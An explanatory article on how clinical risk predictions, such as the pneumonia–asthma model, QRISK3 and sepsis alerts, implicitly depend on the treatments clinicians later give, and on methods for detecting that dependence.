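# How to interpret predictions that depend on what their users do next

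## Why a prediction can depend on what its user does next

Many predictions concern outcomes that someone can still change. A hospital computes a patient's risk of death and then decides how to treat the patient. A family doctor computes a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack and then decides whether to prescribe a drug. The *user* of a prediction is the person or system that receives it and can act before the outcome is settled. A *later action* is anything the user may do before then that can change the outcome. Models learn from past cases in which somebody also acted, so the prediction for a new case reflects those past actions, usually without any mention of them.

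The best-known example is a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients, most likely because hospitals had treated those with asthma so intensively.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a project based at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight statistical and machine-learning methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. The researchers used 9,847 of these records to train models that predicted death in hospital from up to 46 findings at admission, such as age, blood pressure and a history of asthma, then tested the models on the other 4,352. About 11% of all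 the patients died. The models were good at identifying low-risk patients. For seven of the eight, at most two people died among the tenth of test patients (about 435) that the model rated most likely to survive.

But all of these patients had been treated in hospital. To use their records to decide who could be treated at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume, as they acknowledged, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had already made the same point in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, about a rule-learning program trained on these records. The program had learned to separate low from high risk of *inpatient* death, so they labelled its two outputs "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "treat at home" and "admit". Randomly sending some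 pneumonia patients home would have settled the matter, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out as unethical.

The rule that made the project famous appears in neither of these papers. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's rule-learning program concluded that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The project's neural network was its most accurate model, but nobody could inspect what it had learned. It had surely picked up the asthma pattern too, and it might have picked up others like it. The team therefore decided not to use the network on patients and chose logistic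 regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but it stored it in a single weight that a person could change by hand.

The evidence for the intensive-care explanation is weaker than retellings suggest. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls doctors saying that most of the patients with asthma "probably" went into hospital at once, possibly even to intensive care. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, wrote that *all* of them had received aggressive care. None of the 46 findings used as inputs to the models records treatment, so the inputs could not have confirmed either version. Caruana also gives another reason for the low death rate, which is that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. They seek help before the prediction is made, so a patient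 who arrived early would keep that advantage even if the hospital sent them home. Only the part of the advantage that came from treatment would disappear, and nobody knows how large that part was.

Suppose a hospital had used the score as planned. A patient with pneumonia and asthma arrives, gets a low score, and is sent home. The score was based on patients who had received intensive care, but this patient receives none. Caruana and colleagues say that patients with asthma run a much higher risk than others if they stay out of hospital, so some would probably have died who would have survived under the old practice. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The risks of risk assessment* that the project's assumption about home treatment was false. That seems right, but it rests on what clinicians know about asthma, because the database included no patients treated at home and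 so could not show how many would have died there.

### The prediction as a sum over actions

The asthma case has a simple mathematical form. Let x be everything the model has to go on when it makes the prediction, Y the outcome (here, death), and a one of the later actions open to the user. If the list of actions is complete and only one of them can happen, then

P(Y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · P(Y | x, a)

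The left side, the prediction, is the probability of death for a patient with findings x. On the right, P(a | x) is the probability that a patient with those findings receives action a, and P(Y | x, a) is the probability of death among patients with those findings who received it. If treatment unfolds in steps, a can stand for a whole course of treatment. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each action and adds the results. This is the law of total probability, and it holds whether or not the model has a variable for treatment. A model that learns only from x and Y estimates the left side directly, so its prediction already includes the sum over actions.

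The factor P(a | x) describes a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy can be written, like a hospital protocol, or implicit, like a habit. A prediction's *assumed policy* is the one its users are assumed to follow, which is usually the policy in the training data. For the pneumonia models, it consists of the habits of 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988.

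Some invented numbers show how much can hang on it. Say that 90% of patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and that the other 10% go to an ordinary ward, where 25% die. The prediction is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%, comfortably below the 11% average. Now the hospital runs short of beds and sends only 10% of these patients to intensive care. The risk becomes 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 25% = 23%. It has more than tripled, with the same patients and the same treatments. (The calculation carries the 5% and the 25% over to the new policy. That step fails under confounding, for instance if doctors had chosen the ward for patients who were sicker in ways that x leaves out.)

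Sending patients home is even harder to model because no patient in the database went home. P(a | x) for that action is therefore zero, and its term drops out of the sum. The prediction would be 7% whether the probability of death at home was 3% or 60%. Cooper and colleagues had no data to estimate that probability, so they needed an assumption about it.

Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, treat the asthma rule as one instance of a general limitation. When actions affect the training data, supervised learning (fitting a model to known outcomes) captures relationships that the action policy produced and that do not hold once the policy changes. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) makes a similar point about risk assessment tools in medicine and elsewhere: a tool fitted to all observed cases will underestimate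 the untreated risk of cases that used to respond well to treatment, and the underestimate grows with how well the treatment worked.

### Why good test results give no warning

Modellers usually judge a risk model by two properties. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 7% of the patients given a 7% risk should die. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks cases that have the outcome above those that do not. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.857 from their best model and 0.843 from logistic regression.

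Neither calibration nor discrimination can reveal the assumed policy if the test patients were treated under the same policy as the training patients. This was true in the pneumonia study, because the researchers split one database at random. In the invented example, 7% of the test patients with asthma die, as predicted, and calibration is perfect. Raising the asthma score to a medically sensible level would worsen discrimination. The model would rank the test patients less accurately, because those with asthma really did survive more often in the test data.

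The problem remains with methods developed since the 1990s. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review, warns that clinical models that treat interventions as ordinary features can look accurate under usual care but give unreliable predictions of what would happen under other actions.

### Dependence and influence

People often confuse a prediction's dependence on later actions with its influence on them. A prediction *depends* on later actions when its value is based on an assumed policy, because the model learned from cases in which people acted that way. This dependence exists even if nobody reads the prediction. A prediction *influences* later actions when someone reads it and behaves differently as a result.

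A prediction can depend on how patients are treated even when its use doesn't affect their treatment. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that uses predicted mortality to set prices and to put money aside for the care of patients who will survive. The prediction is accurate only if patients with asthma get fast, aggressive treatment. The insurer doesn't change what happens in the emergency room, so they still get that treatment and the low risk is the correct figure to use. "Repairing" the asthma rule by raising the predicted risk would make the insurer's estimates worse. Caruana concludes that a learned pattern is right or wrong only relative to a use, and the example supports this view.

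A prediction can influence what its user does without depending on it. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that the brakes will fail within a month if left alone, and the driver replaces them. The mechanic didn't have to guess what this driver, or drivers in general, would do about worn brakes, because the prediction only covers the case where the brakes are left alone. Risk scores are sometimes meant to make the same kind of prediction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score as the likelihood of a bad outcome if nobody intervenes, and notes that people therefore often read a high score as a recommendation to intervene. It objects that such a score leaves out what would happen if someone did. A score that estimated this likelihood would assume nothing about its users' habits, but could still change what they do. Many scores that people read this way are closer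 to the pneumonia model.

QRISK3 scores depend on treatment decisions and also influence them. The tool estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and British family doctors use it when deciding whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. According to van Geloven and colleagues, its developers ignored that some people in the data started statins during the follow-up years. The score is therefore a risk "under current care", which reflects the prescribing habits of that period. A person can get a low score because similar people went on to take statins. If the doctor then decides against statins because the score is low, one of the conditions that made it low no longer holds. Patients want to know what their risk would be with statins, with a healthier way of life, or with no change at all. Standard clinical models are not built to estimate this, as Sperrin, Jiang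 and colleagues (2026) point out in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*.

It helps to distinguish dependence from influence because they call for different evidence. Dependence arises from how a model was made, so one can look for it in the training data and the practices behind them. Influence concerns what readers do with a prediction, which records from before the release cannot show. When influence changes the predicted outcome, the literature calls this *performative prediction*. Influence need not do any harm. If a doctor sees a low pneumonia score and sends the patient to intensive care as before, the policy that the score assumes has not changed, and the score still holds.

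Hilden and Habbema described both relations well before the asthma rule. In *Prognosis in medicine* (1987), they argued that one cannot separate a prognosis from the medical action being considered, or from what the patient does in response to hearing it. They added that the usual decision-theoretic approach ignores the patient's response.

### Why a list of important features does not show the assumed actions

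People commonly explain a prediction by listing the input features that mattered most. One popular measure is the Shapley value, which *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes as a feature's average impact on an algorithm's prediction. For a pneumonia patient, the list might show that age raised the predicted risk and asthma lowered it. This would describe the model accurately, but it would omit intensive care because that is not an input.

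A better attribution method would not help, because the prediction sums over actions, which leaves a function of x alone. Suppose that in a second hospital, 7% of patients with asthma die whichever treatment they get, while in the invented hospital above, intensive care cuts their risk from 25% to 5%. If the predictions agree for every other kind of patient too, the two hospitals yield the same function. Any method that explains the function by changing its inputs and watching its output must then return the same attributions for both. But moving patients with asthma from intensive care to an ordinary ward would raise their risk of death fivefold in the first hospital and leave it unchanged in the second.

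*Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes two patients who both have a predicted risk of 1%. One may be at low risk only if they are treated in the future, and the score alone does not distinguish them. The paper proposes predicting the likely treatments alongside the risk.

People caught the asthma rule by looking at features, and Murdoch and colleagues rightly present the case as a success for interpretable models. But it took doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma to explain the rule. The rule was also unusually easy to notice because it contradicted medical knowledge. If intensive care had only halved the extra danger from asthma, the feature would have appeared as a moderate risk factor, and probably nobody would have questioned it. Even some reversed signs went unnoticed for two decades. In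 2015, Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but left the question to further investigation.

Caruana warns that deleting suspicious features from the data does not solve the problem either. One likely reason is that other inputs, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information. He prefers to keep the feature and edit its effect after training, by setting the asthma weight to zero or making it positive. That would stop the model from recommending home treatment solely because a patient has asthma, but the new weight would be an expert's guess, since the data contain no patients with asthma who stayed at home.

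## Finding which later actions a prediction rests on

A model's inputs do not show which policy it assumes, so a reader has to look for that policy in the history of the data. A sensible order is to list the actions open to users between the prediction and the outcome, find out how people in the training data came to take them, find out how the developers handled them, and then look for signs of the policy in the model's behaviour. Those signs come last because most have several possible causes, and a reader who already knows, for example, how doctors treated the patients can rule out some of those causes.

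### Which actions, and who took them

The list covers the time between when a user receives the prediction and when the outcome becomes final. It should include anything a doctor or patient can do in that time that could change the outcome, even withholding a treatment that everybody used to get. That time may be a few hours for a sepsis alert, but for QRISK3 it is ten years, long enough for someone to start statins, give up smoking and lose weight. Van Geloven and colleagues also advise separating a treatment that someone has at the start from one that continues over the following years. "Takes a statin today" and "takes statins for the next ten years" are different actions, and a model can account properly for one but not the other.

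The next step is to find out how people in the training data came to receive each action. If a trial assigned it at random, treated and untreated people are alike on average. Otherwise somebody chose who received it, usually with the patient's risk in mind. For example, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, followed 1,678,727 patients of English general practices who had no cardiovascular disease and took no statins at the start. Over a median of 8.9 years, 237,806 of them (14%) started statins. Men started more often than women, and the rate rose with age until about 70 and then fell. Trials had found that statins cut the risk of cardiovascular disease by about a quarter, but the patients who started them went on to have more of it than those who did not, because doctors had mostly picked people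 who were already at high risk.

Doctors made some of those choices using earlier versions of the QRISK score. *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance*, a study of statin side effects, compares British patients whose scores between 2010 and 2013 were above or below 20%. The comparison works only if doctors were more likely to prescribe statins to patients above 20%. By 2017, British guidelines recommended statins from a risk of 10%. A model trained on records from all these years therefore reflects a mix of prescribing rules that perhaps no doctor follows today.

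### What the developers did about the treatment

Developers usually handle a treatment by including it as a predictor, restricting the data to people who did or did not receive it, or ignoring it. Van Geloven and colleagues show that each choice can lead users to misread the prediction in a particular way.

When a model includes treatment as an input, a user can switch it on and off and watch the predicted risk change, which looks like a way of comparing a person's future with and without treatment. PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and its inputs include whether the person takes blood-pressure medication. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic blood pressure of 120. Her predicted risk was 15%, and it fell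 to 11% when they switched the medication off and left everything else unchanged.

The prediction reflects a difference between two groups of women, so it isn't a reason for a reader to stop taking her tablets. Most women on medication got it because they had high blood pressure before, and PREDICT has no input for an earlier diagnosis of hypertension. This is *confounding*, where a common cause of the action and the outcome makes their association differ from the action's effect. The blood-pressure entry makes this worse, because a woman whose pressure has always been 120 and a woman whose tablets brought it down to 120 enter the same number, though their arteries are unlikely to be in the same condition.

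An input that people can change can mislead for reasons other than confounding. Several models built from patients with heart conditions predict lower mortality for those with obesity, which a reader could mistake for a reason to gain weight. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that the choice of patients could explain this prediction. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so patients who have heart disease *without* obesity are more likely to have another cause, perhaps a genetic one, which may be deadlier and which gaining weight would not remove.

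The case with the largest political consequences was a model fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults, which gave smokers a lower hazard of dying from COVID-19 than non-smokers. Its developers warned against reading this causally, but policymakers at first did, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. One likely reason for the result is that the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same lung health hides the harm smoking does through the lungs.

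That explanation is incomplete, because hiding part of a harm can make it look smaller but cannot by itself make it look like a benefit. An earlier version of the paper by van Geloven and colleagues describes a second mechanism that can. A non-smoker with a respiratory disease must have got it from something other than smoking, possibly an inherited weakness that also makes COVID-19 more dangerous. Among people with respiratory disease, non-smokers would then be more vulnerable than smokers. Nobody has shown how much either mechanism contributed.

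*Restricting the data.* Studying only untreated people can give a misleading estimate of the risk without treatment. Had PREDICT's developers done this, the woman's risk without medication would again have come out at around 11%, according to van Geloven and colleagues. The comparison group would still have consisted of people healthy enough not to need the drug. Dropping everyone who starts the drug later also leaves too many early heart attacks in the data. A person who has a heart attack in the first year had little time to start the drug, so they stay in the data, while a person who remains well for nine years had many chances to start it and be dropped.

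Models restricted to treated people are common where the treatment is drastic. One example is ECMO, a form of life support in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. It is expensive, often causes complications, and many patients die despite it, so doctors would like help deciding who should receive it. Van Geloven and colleagues report that all 58 studies in a review of ECMO prediction used only patients who received ECMO, and that 11 of the 58 had the stated aim of guiding the decision to start it. The review itself, *Prognostic models for mortality risk in patients requiring ECMO* (Pladet, Barten and colleagues, 2023), covers 58 *models* from 46 articles, rather than 58 studies, and cites 11 articles for this mismatch between aim and patients.

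Suppose one of these models gives a patient who is not yet on ECMO a 60% risk of death. A doctor might conclude that ECMO is futile, although the patient's risk without it could be 95%. A low predicted risk might make ECMO look worthwhile, although the patient might have survived without it. Even as an estimate of the risk *with* ECMO, the prediction applies only to the kind of patient doctors selected for it in the past. The mistake is easy to make because about two-thirds of the models use information from before ECMO began, so a doctor can fill in every field of those models for a patient who hasn't started it. For a patient already on ECMO, the models at least apply to the right population. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, has the same limitation. Some have proposed using it to decide whether to operate, but everyone in its data had the operation.

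The third choice, ignoring later treatment, produces a prediction under past practice, such as QRISK3's risk under current care. A low score is easy to mistake for the risk without statins. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a high score is also of limited use in deciding whether to treat more aggressively, because the model doesn't estimate what more treatment would achieve. It is often unclear even what "more" would mean, because few developers describe the care their patients received.

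Xu and colleagues built two versions of a ten-year risk model, one with and one without a correction for statins that people started later. For the correction, they assumed from trial results that statins lower everyone's risk by 25%, and used this to estimate the risk without statins. The correction raised the average estimated risk from 17.3% to 18.5% for 65-year-old men and from 9.91% to 10.4% for women of that age. The women's average crossed the 10% threshold for recommending statins, but few people overall moved across it, and the correction had little effect on treatment decisions.

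*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (2018) found a similar problem in almost three million patients, 5.72% of whom started statins during follow-up. A model that ignored statins predicted too low a risk for patients who never started them. Its calibration error was 0.110. The scale appears to be log-odds, which would mean that the true odds were about 12% higher than predicted. A model that accounted for statins had an error close to zero.

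So van Geloven and colleagues are right that QRISK3 does not estimate the risk without statins, but for most people the difference is probably small. A rough guide to its size is the share of people who take the ignored action multiplied by the fraction of risk it removes. A minority of people take statins, which remove about a quarter of the risk. In the invented asthma example, 90% of patients received intensive care, which removed four-fifths of their risk. Because the method is the same in both cases, readers need to know about the treatment to tell the harmless case from the deadly one.

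### Effects with the wrong sign

Documentation is often thin, especially for commercial models, so the model's behaviour may be the best evidence available. One sign that a prediction rests on later actions is a feature that shifts it in the wrong direction, as asthma did. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for such effects systematically. They used generalized additive models, which add up a separate risk curve for each feature, so a person can plot and inspect each one. Besides the old pneumonia data, they studied three sets of intensive-care records collected over decades at one Boston hospital.

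Lengerich and colleagues found a clear example in blood sodium. A healthy level is between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre, and risk should climb steadily above that. In all three datasets it climbed at first but turned downwards at 150, and patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. The researchers found in the newest dataset's treatment records that doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards. Creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. In the newest dataset, risk was highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell beyond that, while the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.

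If the correct sign is medically well established, a wrong sign is good evidence that a curve reflects something besides the biology of the feature, but it doesn't identify the cause. PREDICT's medication entry has the wrong sign because of why people were given the drug. The obesity result may come from how patients were selected, and the smoking result from the other inputs. The type of input is one clue to the cause. If the input is a treatment, confounding is the first thing to suspect. If it describes the patient's illness, as asthma and sodium do, a later treatment is a more likely explanation, and treatment records like those for sodium can support it.

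Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from the care that the sickest receive. That may be true, but the two groups may also have different illnesses. Many people with very high creatinine may have long-standing kidney failure and be used to dialysis, whereas a moderate rise can be part of a sudden collapse of several organs. The curve cannot show whether the treatment worked or the patients were different to begin with. Lengerich and colleagues say that only prospective studies could establish the causal link.

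### Jumps at round numbers

Treatment rules often change abruptly at round numbers, although human bodies do not. Suppose that the untreated risk rises smoothly with some blood measurement and reaches 20% at the value where doctors start a treatment that halves it. If every doctor follows the rule exactly, the observed risk drops from 20% to 10% at that value. If some doctors start a little earlier and others later, the drop spreads out and the curve has a hump instead. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment effect and adherence, and the resulting curves showed these jumps and humps.

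They also turned the idea into a search procedure. To test for a jump, they replace a small stretch of the fitted curve with a straight line and measure how much worse the new curve fits the data. To find humps, they look for places where the curve changes from rising to falling. They don't search for valleys, because a valley is usually the healthy range.

In the pneumonia data, the risk rose steeply between 30 and 40 milligrams per decilitre of blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, and then stayed flat up to 80. The pattern at 40 was sharper for men than for women, which suggests that doctors followed the threshold more strictly for men. In the oldest intensive-care records, the risk also jumped at ages 50, 55, 60 and 80. The first three jumps faded in later records, but the one at 80 remained. Turning 80 has no biological effect, so that jump is a very direct sign of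 human decisions.

Still, a jump shows only that something changes at the threshold. In the pneumonia data, risk rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80, which Lengerich and colleagues read as a sign of a treatment threshold. But if doctors begin an effective treatment below 80, risk should *fall* there. The jump fits a harmful treatment, or care that doctors withdraw, at least as well. A jump could also be due to chance where few patients have values near the threshold. Lengerich and colleagues refit their models on 100 resampled versions of the data to show where a curve is uncertain, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real jump but does not remove it.

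The absence of a jump proves even less, because many treatments follow no numerical threshold, and decisions that weigh several measurements together smooth the curve. Smoother models such as spline curves and neural networks can also miss a jump that is present in the data, so Lengerich and colleagues chose models built from decision trees, which can reproduce jumps.

### Accuracy that falls before treatment

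Another check is to remove all data recorded after clinicians began to act and see how well the model still predicts. This directly measures dependence on actions taken before a prediction, and the link to later actions is less direct. For example, a hospital model may use the fact that a doctor has ordered a test. Its predictions then depend on doctors continuing to notice the illness and order tests without its help. If they start waiting for the model's alert, the orders come later and the model loses part of its input.

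Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-studied case. Modellers usually test sepsis models on predictions made before the patient meets a formal definition of the illness, but doctors rarely wait that long to start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases, and on average they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition. A model can therefore make its prediction before the patient meets the definition but after a doctor would have started treatment.

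Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured what this does to the Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used in American hospitals. The model calculates a new score every 20 minutes from the patient's electronic record, and its inputs include antibiotics. The data came from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the moment when clinicians began to suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

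| Predictions counted | Epic model, AUROC | Sepsis cases the Epic model flagged | Simple model, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | not reported |
| Only before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 0.60 |
| Only before the definition and any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 0.51 |

Before clinicians acted, the Epic model was no better than guessing. When Kamran and colleagues used each type of order separately as the cut-off, the AUROC fell the most with blood cultures (to 0.53) and the least with fluids (to 0.61). That fits the idea that the model picks up clinical suspicion, since doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the 0.53 as the model giving higher scores to 53% of patients who got sepsis. But an AUROC of 0.53 means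 that if you pair a random patient who got sepsis with a random patient who didn't, the model gives the first a higher score about 53% of the time.

Copied suspicion doesn't explain the whole fall, because earlier predictions also have less data to draw on. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on record when the first sign of treatment appeared, against 79 when they met the definition. The simple model used no orders, yet its performance still fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. The difference of about 0.06 is a crude estimate of how much of the fall comes from the Epic model's reliance on what clinicians do, since the two models also differ in other ways. When Kamran and colleagues compared patients with similar numbers of orders, the Epic model still performed worse before treatment, but the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew.

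The test can show that a model adds little before its users have acted, which is the result that matters for an early warning system. It cannot show how a prediction depends on actions that come afterwards. For instance, early antibiotics may stop some patients from meeting the definition of sepsis. Those patients count as healthy in the training data, and a model may learn that people like them are safe. Removing the data recorded after treatment doesn't change their outcome labels.

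### A checklist applied to QRISK3

QRISK3 is a good model for trying the whole procedure because its developers described their data unusually well. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, used the records of 7,889,803 patients of English general practices between 1998 and 2015. Their paper contains answers to most of the questions and shows that QRISK3 combines all three ways of handling treatment.

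| Question | Answer for QRISK3 |
| --- | --- |
| What can users do before the outcome? | Over ten years, start or stop statins and blood-pressure drugs, stop smoking, lose weight. |
| How did people in the data come to do it? | Doctors and patients chose, under guidelines that changed during the study. 8.8% of patients started statins after entry. |
| Did the developers restrict the data? | Yes. They left out 336,928 people who already took statins. |
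| Did they include a treatment as a predictor? | Yes. "Treated hypertension" means a diagnosis plus at least one drug. Steroids and some antipsychotics are also predictors. |
| Did they ignore a treatment? | Yes. The model takes no account of statins that people started later. |
| Does an effect have the wrong sign? | Treated hypertension goes with a hazard about two-thirds higher. |
| Are there jumps at thresholds? | The curves for age and body mass index are smooth by design, so a jump could not appear. |
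| Does accuracy fall before treatment? | The paper has no such test. |

The 8.8% figure understates how many people start statins within ten years, because half of the patients had less than 4.4 years of follow-up. The higher hazard for treated hypertension isn't evidence against the drugs, because the entry combines the illness with its treatment and neither can be removed separately. In the test practices, women had an average predicted risk of 4.7% and an observed risk of 5.8%. This shortfall must have a cause other than statins, because patients in the test practices could start them too.

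The score estimates the risk for people who take no statins today and whose doctors will prescribe them later about as often as doctors did between 1998 and 2015. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues sometimes depart from that reading, as when they suggest that the score may identify patients with type 1 diabetes whose risk is under 10% and who may therefore not want statins. To decide whether to take statins, these patients need to know their risk *without* them. The national guideline of 2014 recommended offering statins to everyone over 40 with type 1 diabetes. If doctors already tended to do this in earlier years, these patients' scores depend on later statin use more than most, and a low score is a poor reason to refuse the drug.

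## Modelling the later actions beside the outcome

The QRISK3 checklist describes a whole model, and its findings hold for patients on average, but a doctor looking at one patient's score needs to know which treatments that score depends on. To show this, Loreaux and colleagues at Google proposed in 2022 that the doctor see, beside the risk of death, the probability that the patient will receive each of 13 treatments. These probabilities come from an *action model*, which estimates how likely each later action is from the information available at the time of the prediction. It supplies the factor P(a | x) in the sum over actions, which the score alone does not show. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh had recommended in 2019 that risk models include predictions of treatment, but the Google paper seems to be the first to offer such predictions as an explanation of a score.

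### One network with fourteen outputs

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Loreaux and colleagues took each patient's first stay and excluded patients under 15 and stays shorter than 2 days or longer than 14, which left 18,335 stays. They used 80% of these for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing (1,712 stays, with 141 deaths). The network makes its predictions at hour 24, when nobody knows whether a patient will stay another day, so a doctor cannot tell whether the patient will meet the length limits and so belong to the population the model was trained on.

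The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a sequence of events and updates an internal summary after each one. Here the events are the time-stamped entries in a patient's record, each with a clinical code and often a value. After the first 24 hours, fourteen output "heads" turn the same summary into fourteen probabilities. One is the probability of death before the end of the stay in intensive care. The others are the probabilities that, in the same period, doctors will start

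- drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors) or change the force of the heartbeat (inotropes);
- sedatives, painkillers, or paralytics, which relax the muscles completely;
- anticoagulants, diuretics or intravenous antibiotics;
- either of two kinds of rapid fluid infusion, or a transfusion of plasma or red cells;
- mechanical ventilation.

Training minimises the summed cross-entropy of all fourteen predictions:

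L = − Σⱼ Σᵢ [ yᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − yᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ) ]

Here i runs over the stays and j over the fourteen events, yᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and pᵢⱼ is the predicted probability. A prediction of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily. The formula puts no extra weight on death. Thirteen of the fourteen tasks concern treatment, and they probably have the most influence on what the shared summary contains.

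### How well it predicts treatment

For comparison, Loreaux and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the measurements behind SOFA and SAPS II, two standard scores of how ill an intensive-care patient is. For death, the AUROC was 0.69 with the SOFA measurements, 0.76 with the SAPS II measurements and 0.82 for the network. The results for treatments varied much more.

| Event after hour 24 | Share of test stays | Network, AUROC | Better of the two regressions, AUROC |
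| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 8.2% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Paralytics | 0.9% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Antibiotics | 85.7% | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Diuretics | 17.9% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Red-cell transfusion | 30.6% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Vasopressors | 17.9% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Plasma transfusion | 6.0% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Crystalloid (salt-solution) infusion | 39.9% | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Ventilation | 12.8% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The 0.96 for paralytics is based on only 16 test cases. The network is worst at predicting ventilation, one of the most consequential treatments on the list.

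Loreaux and colleagues suggest that several treatment predictions may be more reliable signals than the risk of death, partly because they have a higher AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged patients who have the event) against the share of events caught. Seven treatments do have a higher AUPRC than death in the paper's figures. But guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the event's frequency, so common events start from a higher baseline. The network's 0.55 for crystalloid infusions is not far above the 0.40 from guessing, while its 0.39 for death is almost five times the 0.08 from guessing.

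They also checked how well the network predicts which treatments each patient received. If a patient received three, they took the three treatments with the highest predicted probabilities and counted how many were correct. The average share correct was 0.89 for patients with one treatment, between 0.71 and 0.76 for those with two to five, and 0.81 for those with six or more. Both regressions reached 0.84 for patients with one treatment, probably because most of them got antibiotics, so the network's 0.89 is less impressive than it looks. The measure also uses the number of treatments, which a doctor learns only when the stay is over.

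Intensive-care models have become more accurate since then. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) compares six methods of predicting death in hospital and reports AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.89. The patients were different, so comparing these figures with the earlier 0.82 gives only a rough measure of progress. A more accurate prediction of death would still need the same explanation, because it too would sum over the possible treatments.

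### Low risk with heavy treatment

To show what the 13 treatment probabilities add, Loreaux and colleagues used them alone to sort the test patients into nine clusters. One cluster combined a low predicted risk of death with a high total of predicted treatment. A clinical review found that its members were recovering from heart or chest surgery. They were more likely than average to get diuretics and antibiotics and less likely to get sedatives or ventilation. Loreaux and colleagues say clinicians should read the low risk as already including this care, without which it "may have been much higher".

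The network's clusters show that low risk and heavy treatment go together, but they cannot show how much of the low risk is due to the treatment. Surgeons tend to operate on people they expect to survive, so these patients might have been at low risk even with somewhat less treatment.

The paper's other example concerns two men between 80 and 85 who had just had bypass surgery on several heart vessels and came off the ventilator within a day. Their predicted risks of death were similar and in the lowest tenth. The network gave the first man a higher probability of receiving diuretics, and the second higher probabilities of receiving a transfusion, fluids and vasopressors. The second man did have a harder time. He needed a transfusion, vasopressors after his blood pressure fell, and treatment for a new heart-rhythm disorder, while the first had a fast heartbeat and high blood pressure. Loreaux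 and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so the match is little evidence of how often such forecasts come true.

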